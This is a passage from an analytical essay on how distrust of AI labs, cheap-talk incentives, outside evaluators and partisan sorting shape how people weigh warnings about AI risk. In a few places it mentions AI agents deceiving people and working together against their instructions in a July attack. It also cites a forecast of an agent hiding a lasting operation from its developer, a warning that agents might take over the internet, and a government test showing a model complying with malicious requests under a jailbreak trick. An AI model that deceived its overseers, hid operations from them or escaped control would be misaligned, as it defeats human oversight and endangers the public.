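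Mowshowitz on one side, and Kapoor and Narayanan on the other, could both find their predictions confirmed by the same attack because the predictions were compatible. People worried about catastrophic risk had expected AI systems to deceive people and work together against their instructions, and Kapoor and Narayanan had expected such behavior to be discovered while it was still fairly harmless. The attack fits both predictions, so it does little to show which worldview is right. Cotra's forecast is a better test, because an agent that could hide a lasting operation from its own developer would be much harder to catch while the damage was still small.

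## How much does it matter who produced the evidence?

Few people can examine an advanced AI system for themselves. They learn about its dangers from others, often from the company that built it, and they disagree about how much to believe what they hear. Two readers who start with the same estimate of the risk can therefore draw different conclusions from the same warning.

### How distrust weakens a warning

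Suppose a lab tests a new model and announces whether it is dangerous. Because tests are imperfect, an honest lab would report danger 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 8, so a reader who had put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it to 67%.

A second reader also starts at 20%, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab would report danger whatever it found. For this reader, the chance of a warning is:

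if the model is dangerous: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

if the model is safe: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6, and the reader's credence rises only to 29%. This reader doesn't have to think anybody is lying, because the lab's staff might be so worried that they sincerely see danger in every result.

| Chance that the lab would report danger regardless | Likelihood ratio of its warning | Credence after the warning, starting from 20% |
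|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 67% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 21% |

A slight suspicion that a lab would issue a warning whatever it found makes its warnings much weaker evidence. An honest lab rarely raises a false alarm, so even a 10% chance that the lab would warn regardless nearly doubles how often the reader expects a warning about a safe model.

Repeating the warning doesn't help persuade the suspicious reader either. If an honest lab ran a second, independent test and warned again, the two warnings together would have a likelihood ratio of 64. For the suspicious reader, the ratio stays at about 1.6, because a lab that always warns would have warned both times.

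However, this reader should not discount a reassuring report from the same lab. A lab that always reports danger would never call a model safe, so the report must have come from an honest lab. Someone who instead suspects that the lab would call any model safe should give its warnings the full ratio of 8 and discount its reassurances. So it matters which way people think a source leans, as well as how much they trust it.

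### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different response from the one the listener would choose knowing the truth.

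In a simple model, danger ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The lab knows the true level and wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 higher, perhaps because powerful-sounding products attract investors. If the public believed exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the lab would have to add more, and the exact figures would soon stop being informative.

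The public can still believe vaguer statements. Suppose the lab says "low" for any level below 0.3 and "high" for anything above, so the public takes "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. A lab that finds a level of 0.25 wants the public to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to say "high". The public learns something true, though less than the lab knows. The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the lab can convey, and if it wants the public to believe a level 0.25 or more above the true one, the public should ignore it completely.

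A statement carries more weight if making it hurts the speaker enough to deter someone who didn't mean it. The reader in the earlier example gives a 50% chance that the lab would report danger whatever it found. Suppose the warning will now lose the lab a large contract, and the reader thinks such a lab would still warn only one time in ten, while an honest lab would warn as often as before. The likelihood ratio then rises from 1.6 to 4.5.

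Making a sacrifice is good evidence that people believe what they say, but it doesn't show that they are right. If a reader worries that AI labs attract people who were already frightened of AI, a resignation or a lost contract won't remove that worry, because frightened people make sacrifices too.

Crawford and Sobel's model also assumes that the public knows which way the speaker leans. In the AI debate, people can't agree on that.

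### Hype, capture or understatement?

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging startups.

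Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, the California transparency law it had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His reply is a good answer about small startups but doesn't address larger rivals. Anthropic also helped pass laws in New York and Illinois, and Amodei now wants binding rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with technical tests for the most advanced models. Such rules would cost Anthropic money, but they might cost a newcomer more, so supporting them isn't clearly against Anthropic's interest.

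The accusation has recurred. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign, Yann LeCun told a worried US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. In June 2026 the company warned that AI might soon design its own successors and said the world should have the option of slowing down. Some critics were unconvinced, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Several readers of Marcus's newsletter dismissed the warning as marketing ahead of a public share sale by Anthropic. These few comments don't show how common that view is.

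Other critics think the labs understate the danger. A company that frightened its customers or regulators too much might lose sales or the freedom to build its next model. In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is on the concerned side, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had described grave dangers in a January 2026 essay and then essentially affirmed his commitment to racing.

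Amodei had himself discounted some voices on AI risk in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he wrote that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. By September he was noting that Anthropic's own warnings had drawn accusations of "doomerism."

The two complaints are compatible, since a lab could exaggerate the power of its next model while playing down the faults of the one it is selling. But they lead people to correct the same statement in opposite directions. Suppose a lab's safety lead puts the chance of extinction at 10%. Someone who thinks insiders triple their true estimates in public will infer that the lead's real figure is about 3%, while someone who thinks insiders cut theirs to a third will infer 30%. These two people could have agreed about the risk before the statement,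 yet their interpretations of it differ by a factor of nine.

### The statements of September 2026

Three statements from people at Anthropic within five days tested how the public responds to warnings that required different levels of personal sacrifice. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left the industry altogether. He insisted that the fear inside the labs was not a marketing stunt, anticipating the usual suspicion.

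His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. But the same article noted that skeptics think such talk helps make AI products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply agreeing with Coxon. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." This second admission is more damaging because it reflects badly on his employer and his own team. Stanciuc gave it weight because it came on the record from the person responsible for the work, rather than from a leak or a disgruntled former employee. The admission is also easier to assess than a probability, since Anthropic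 could answer it by publishing a plan.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July attack, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that labs in democracies then agree on limits, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei had already said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

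Rival company heads responded warmly. Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, in a reply that Reece (2026) quoted in *Pacing the frontier*. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also expressed support, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and that neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. A skeptic can discount the support because an agreement to slow down together would spare each company the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

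Critics made this point about cost. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the labs to agree not to build it, and that they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel." The communications scholar Dave Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

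By late October Sacks had a harsher reading, which the Chinese blogger 历史的进城 (2026) relayed in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*. In this account, Sacks called the essay an alibi. He argued that Amodei must have known the whole world would never agree to slow down, so the offer required no sacrifice and gave Anthropic an excuse to continue. This is a fair objection to conditional promises in general, since a speaker who is sure that the condition will fail doesn't expect to have to keep the promise.

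Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic said on November 30 it had unilaterally put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

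It is hard to say what the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Investors may have thought the delay made a disaster or a harsh law less likely, or just liked the publicity. Either way, a reader who already regarded Anthropic's warnings as marketing has little reason to treat the delay as a sacrifice.

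People may have responded more strongly to speakers who gave up more. Coxon's thread had drawn 169 million views by September 13, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. Both gave up jobs over safety, but Leike soon joined Anthropic, while Coxon left the field. If Lambert is right that the July attack had made people more receptive, though, the difference in what they gave up can't explain the whole difference in attention. View counts also don't show whether people believed either of them.

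Polling suggests that some beliefs changed. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research chart, dated September 9 and based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% of people thought advanced AI was somewhat or very likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described it as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. The chart's date rules out any effect from Amodei's essay. A reader can discount this poll too, because Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats and a think tank had criticized the firm's earlier AI polling for leading questions.

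Some people rejected the warnings without questioning anyone's motives. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AIs to fight back. A sacrifice by Coxon or Amodei would not affect either argument.

A warning from many people is sometimes more persuasive than one that required a large sacrifice. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. A statement signed by employees of competing companies is hard to dismiss as one company's marketing. But several warnings are much stronger evidence than one only if the reasons for doubting them are independent. Two labs' warnings with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each combine to about 2.7 if each lab might be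 exaggerating independently of the other. If a single motive, such as an industry-wide need for investment, would explain both warnings, the second adds almost nothing.

### Warnings from a rival state

Governments have stronger reasons than newspaper readers to suspect each other's warnings. American statements about the danger of AI often come with proposals to keep China behind. Amodei, for example, argues in his essay that coordinating the pace of AI development would allow more time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI," and he supports controls on exports to China. A Chinese official could believe that Amodei's fear is sincere and still conclude that his plan would leave China second.

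The Chinese government expressed this suspicion in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It called for AI to remain under human control but opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. After the Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure, and the American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI.

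American officials discount Chinese proposals in a similar way. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that Chinese companies have influenced international work on AI governance to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at a Washington think tank, argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that China's record of mishandling and concealing disasters makes an AI accident there more likely. A Chinese official's promise of caution will not reassure someone who accepts this argument.

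Language adds to the problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." An American who reads that Beijing wants *anquan* in AI may wonder whether it wants to prevent accidents or to protect the Communist Party from criticism. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment nevertheless argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about catastrophic risks was growing among Chinese scientists and policymakers. The evidence for this change includes a party resolution of July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI safety. Such documents deserve more weight than speeches at international summits, because the party writes them mainly to instruct its own officials and has less to gain from using them to mislead foreigners.

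Disputes among Americans also give foreign readers reasons to doubt American warnings. When 历史的进城 posted Sacks's remarks on a Chinese financial site, Chinese readers could read a presidential adviser's claim that a leading American warning was an excuse. This was one post, but an official in Beijing who wanted to dismiss American talk of AI risk could easily find Americans who agreed.

The US government's tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how a finding can be partly sound and still persuade few people on the other side. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%.

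Readers had reasons to distrust the source. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the report a political attack and pointed out that it contained no evidence of hidden spying features. Hartford has his own interest, since restrictions on open models would affect his work.

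Yet readers don't have to trust CAISI to accept the finding about safeguards. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's own researchers had written in *Nature* that users could manipulate their R1 model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. That admission was against the company's interest. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so testers in any country with enough computing power can check the finding by repeating the experiment.

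Outsiders have a harder time checking why CAISI chose these tests and comparisons. A Chinese reader could accept every number and still suspect that the agency would have published something else if DeepSeek had done well.

### What outside evaluators can add

A reader who distrusts a lab can give more weight to the same warning from an outside evaluator. If the reader sees a 50% chance that the lab would report danger regardless, but only a 10% chance that the evaluator would, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 4.3 from the evaluator and 1.6 from the lab. Amodei's plan to embed evaluators inside companies is partly an attempt to gain this advantage. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him conceding that although Anthropic's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

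The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a company can't gain by hiding a test result if the public knows that the company has the result and could prove it. A company with an excellent result will publish, so silence suggests a worse one. A company with a merely good result then publishes to avoid that suspicion, and so on down to the worst. This reasoning fails if the public doesn't know which tests exist, because a company can then leave out a bad result with less suspicion. An evaluator with an employee's access could tell the public that a test had taken place, even if the company kept the details secret.

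Whether this works depends on the evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. METR disclosed this against its own interest, which counts in favor of its honesty. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because they are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such backing.

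People can also discount METR's findings as either too mild or too alarming. Someone who fears that labs hide danger will expect an evaluator to soften its findings to keep its access. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence, but someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger would expect a friendly evaluator to exaggerate it too.

Governments pay the staff of their own institutes, but the institutes still need companies' goodwill to see unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor obtained early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements in 2024. The US government is therefore freer to examine a Chinese model that anyone can download than an unreleased American one. A law like the one Amodei wants could give an American agency a right of access that no lab could withdraw. But it would not make the agency's findings more convincing to the Chinese government,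 which has no more reason to trust an American agency than an American company.

An evaluator can also earn trust by publishing results that its critics didn't expect. METR's report on the July attack embarrassed OpenAI, which had given it access, so anyone who thought METR would always protect the labs should now be less sure of that. But the report doesn't reassure people who expect METR to find danger everywhere. They would learn more from a report that METR had full access, searched hard for dangerous behavior and found none.

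## Have positions on AI risk sorted by party and identity?

Most voters can't judge an AI company's warning for themselves, and few know enough about its evaluators to decide whether they are independent. But they can see how politicians they trust respond. When many people follow those politicians, positions on an issue line up with party membership, which political scientists call sorting. This happened with climate change in the United States, and by September 2026 there were signs that it was starting to happen with AI.

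### How an issue sorts

John Zaller described how opinions start to sort by party in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people don't follow policy closely. They tend to accept arguments from politicians they trust and resist arguments from those they don't. While the leaders of both parties say much the same about an issue, it is hard to predict a voter's opinion of it from their party. Once the leaders disagree, their most attentive supporters adopt their positions first, because they are the ones who hear about the disagreement. Politicians are also influenced by the donors who fund their campaigns and the allies whose support they need. Eventually the position may become a sign of membership, so that people who hold a different one have to justify it to their friends.

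Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong party cues can be in *Party over Policy* (2003). He asked students about generous and harsh welfare proposals. Liberal students supported even a harsh proposal if they read that Democrats in Congress backed it, and conservative students supported even a generous one if they read that Republicans did. The students mostly denied that the party's position had influenced them.

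Sorting means that opinions line up more closely with party, while polarization means that they move further apart. Suppose 25 of 50 Democrats and 25 of 50 Republicans fear AI. If 15 more Democrats start to worry and 15 Republicans stop, 40 Democrats and 10 Republicans will fear AI. The population is still split 50–50, but you can now guess most people's opinions from their party. Opinion would polarize if people who had put the risk at 5% moved to 0.1% or 50%, whichever party they belonged to.

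The parties may differ over regulation for reasons other than cues from their leaders. Two voters who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about whether a new federal agency would reduce it, for example because one of them already distrusts most regulators. A growing gap between the parties in how dangerous they think AI is would be better evidence of sorting.

### Voters are moving apart, but not on everything

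Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans became less worried about AI and Democrats more so. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults that Anderson and Bishop reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The 2025 figures alone seem to show no sorting by party, but they were recorded as the two trends crossed.

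Worry about extinction has followed a similar course. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%.

The size of the gap depends on the question. The table below includes two questions from a September Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, which Landymore (2026) covered in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The off-switch question comes from *The AI Safety Majority* by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. The question about safety and innovation comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's progress, and in the fall, AP-NORC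 asked 2,140 adults a similar question, which Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The last row is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Opinion | Date of poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
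| AI is advancing too quickly | May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| AI development should pause | September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
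| The risks of AI are very serious | September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

A five-point gap in a poll of about a thousand people could be due to chance, but the gaps at the bottom of the table are too large for that. Members of both parties want AI to be safe. They differ more about how bad things already are, and a Republican who says AI is developing too quickly in the United States is partly criticizing a president they probably support.

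The gap between the parties over AI's speed was 5 points in the spring and 22 in late September. In between, Trump publicly dismissed the warnings of extinction, so Republicans may have followed his cue. But the two figures come from different pollsters, who worded their questions differently, and nobody appears to have asked both parties the same question just before and just after his remarks.

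The parties are still close on extinction risk. In a group with equal numbers of Harris and Trump voters, about 54% of those who see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity would be Harris voters. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that it could were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. In a separate study, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its full model, which included a range of personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

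### Are Republican voters following Trump?

On September 10, Trump said that he had no concerns about AI extinction and that the US led China by about a year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). If Republicans simply copied their leader, we would expect them to have agreed with him soon afterwards.

Many did not. In the survey *Trump and AI*, which began five days later, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Republicans preferred safety to innovation by 73% to 18%, yet more of them thought that Trump put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%). Some of those who preferred safety must therefore have thought that Trump put innovation first.

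Five days is a short time for a cue to spread, and a third of Republicans couldn't say what Trump's priority was. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used Trump's habit of endorsing both liberal and conservative policies to tell some people that he supported the liberal version of a policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever version they were told he supported, especially those who knew little about politics. Republican opinion on AI could therefore shift further if Trump keeps repeating his view, or shift back if he changes it.

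Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The Democrats led by 51% to 46% in an April poll by Fox News (2026), but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the Republicans had a small lead by September in a New York Times/Siena poll. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, more people answered "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other issue, including 22% of each party.

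The parties divide more clearly over whether to work with other countries. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 58% of Democrats but 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a large group of allies. The parties disagreed about alliances long before most people had heard of AI safety, so older loyalties could explain much of this gap. Even so, two voters who are equally afraid of AI can want opposite policies from their government. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

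Trust in regulators depends partly on who is in power. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about the federal government as new, and that difference may not last after a change of president.

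Opinions of AI companies have also diverged by party. Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Republicans' views had grown more positive and Democrats' had turned sharply negative, according to The Washington Times (2026). Democrats are also more worried about the danger, even though distrust of the companies could lead people to dismiss their warnings as hype. Perhaps many Democrats take the industry's warnings as admissions that the danger is real.

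### Two votes on the same measure

Congress has rarely voted on AI risk, and its most famous vote on AI is easy to misread. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215–214 to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Every Democrat opposed the bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a revised version of the moratorium.

AI divides the parties less neatly than the House vote suggests, and there is more disagreement about it than the Senate vote suggests. The House bill also covered taxes and health care, and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, a compromise had collapsed the night before the vote. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voted to keep it.

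The moratorium's opponents also had many reasons unrelated to extinction. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, wanted to protect children and musicians. Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. The vote shows that Republicans will defy their leaders to protect state laws on AI, but it doesn't show what any senator thought about catastrophic risk.

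### The factions in each party

Republicans still disagree about regulating AI. Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override such laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights." It also reports that the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that most Republican voters don't accept that leaving AI unregulated would be best.

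Vice President JD Vance has sounded like both wings of the party. In Paris in February 2025, he told world leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, which is close to the view of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. But that May, Vance told The New York Times he had read "AI 2027," the scenario in which AI escapes human control. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if the danger became clear, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

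Among populist Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 that would require companies to submit advanced AI to federal testing, including for loss of control, before releasing it. That October, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it.

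After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the conservative site Townhall reported his warning in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026). The article appeared the day before Trump's remarks, so it was not following his lead. Charlie Sykes, a longtime conservative commentator who opposes Trump, also treated the warnings as serious in *Begun the AI Wars Have* (Sykes, 2026).

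Democrats are divided too. Some focus mainly on harms that AI already causes. Senator Ed Markey, for example, has proposed a civil rights law against discrimination by algorithms. Others worry about extreme risks. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against mass casualties and other disasters. A third group puts growth first, and it helped defeat the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, partly because they feared it would hurt innovation in the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder transparency law by Wiener. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, went much further in September 2026, when he promised a bill to pause AI development.

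### Money for both parties

Political donors could push these factions to align with their parties, but so far the biggest AI groups have sought allies in both parties. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Meta has financed its own committees to support friendly candidates in state elections.

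On the other side, former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. Some of the group's first advertisements supported Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

Both networks set up separate committees for Republicans and Democrats, which donors would have little reason to do if they thought one party was already on their side. But donations can also align a party with one side. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main political committee in 2025, which may suggest to Democrats that OpenAI is on the other side. And a candidate who wins with help from one of these networks has a reason to keep its support, whatever they thought about AI before.

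### Doomers and accelerationists

Experts already disagreed widely in 2022, before either party had a clear position, so party doesn't explain this disagreement. But experts have group identities of their own.

"Doomer" is mostly an insult for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, while some people call themselves "accelerationists." Members of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, put "e/acc" after their names on social media to show that they wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics." A reader who agrees with him about nuclear power may feel that they should also have a low P(doom).

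Effective altruism (EA) plays a similar role on the concerned side. People connected with it founded or funded many AI safety organizations, so someone who abandons the movement's views may risk their job and friendships. The name also became a liability. After OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, critics blamed the board members' links to EA. In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she didn't identify with the term, although she and several colleagues had long-standing ties to the movement.

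It's hard to tell how much these identities affect people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. People with similar views often choose the same employers and friends, so a group can look conformist even if every member reached their opinion independently. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side expected to learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds, which may reflect loyalty or just trust in those people's judgment. Some people in Field's survey agreed both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that people overstate the risk, which few would do if they had to choose a side. The rival teams behind "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" also wrote an essay together.

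The labels do more obvious damage to discussion. They put someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5% in the same camp as someone who estimates it at 95%, though the first may be closer to the skeptics in most practical decisions. People can also use the labels to dismiss an author as a doomer or an accelerationist without reading the argument.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, people's politics are related to their opinions of AI, but the main parties haven't taken opposite sides on the danger. Perez and Dutta (2025) used the British Social Attitudes survey to compare people on two scales, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. People with right-wing views tended to see more benefit in a range of AI applications. Yet Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and founded the government's AI Safety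 Institute. The Labour government that followed kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. Both governments also wanted AI to speed up economic growth.

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. No party group has a majority, so a law usually needs support from several of them. Much of the act deals with ordinary products and with rights, although it also requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic risks." The vote therefore shows broad agreement on regulating AI, but it doesn't show that the parties agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

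These examples suggest that voters' left–right differences don't have to produce a party split over AI risk. In a two-party system with primaries, politicians have stronger reasons to oppose their rivals' positions. But European governments have also had less to lose from regulation, because most leading AI companies are American.

### Will AI go the way of climate change?

Climate change shows how far opinion can sort by party. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Scientists became more certain over the next decade, but the parties diverged. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought the effects had begun, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans, as Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported in *A Widening Gap* (2008).

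As with AI, Democrats and Republicans started with similar levels of concern about climate change, and then Democrats became more worried while Republicans did not. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters' growing doubt about climate change followed cues from Democratic politicians more closely than cues from Republican ones. Republican voters seem to have noticed which side was raising the alarm and moved away from it. If so, a pause bill from Sanders could do more to make Republicans doubt the danger of AI than anything Trump says about it.

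Whether people accept a risk can also depend on the proposed remedy. For *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told people about a forecast of rising temperatures along with a way to respond. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the response was government regulation, and 55% did when it was free-market technology. Many of the remedies for AI risk involve regulation or international agreements, which Republicans tend to like less, so an honest dislike of the policy can turn into doubt about the danger.

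The oil industry spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas some of the people warning most loudly about AI run AI companies. Only 26% of people in the Politico poll thought those warnings were a marketing stunt. The AI industry also funds both sides of the political fight. Many Republican voters distrust large technology companies and fear for their jobs, which gives politicians like Hawley and DeSantis a reason to resist the White House. Climate skeptics in the party never faced such strong internal opposition.

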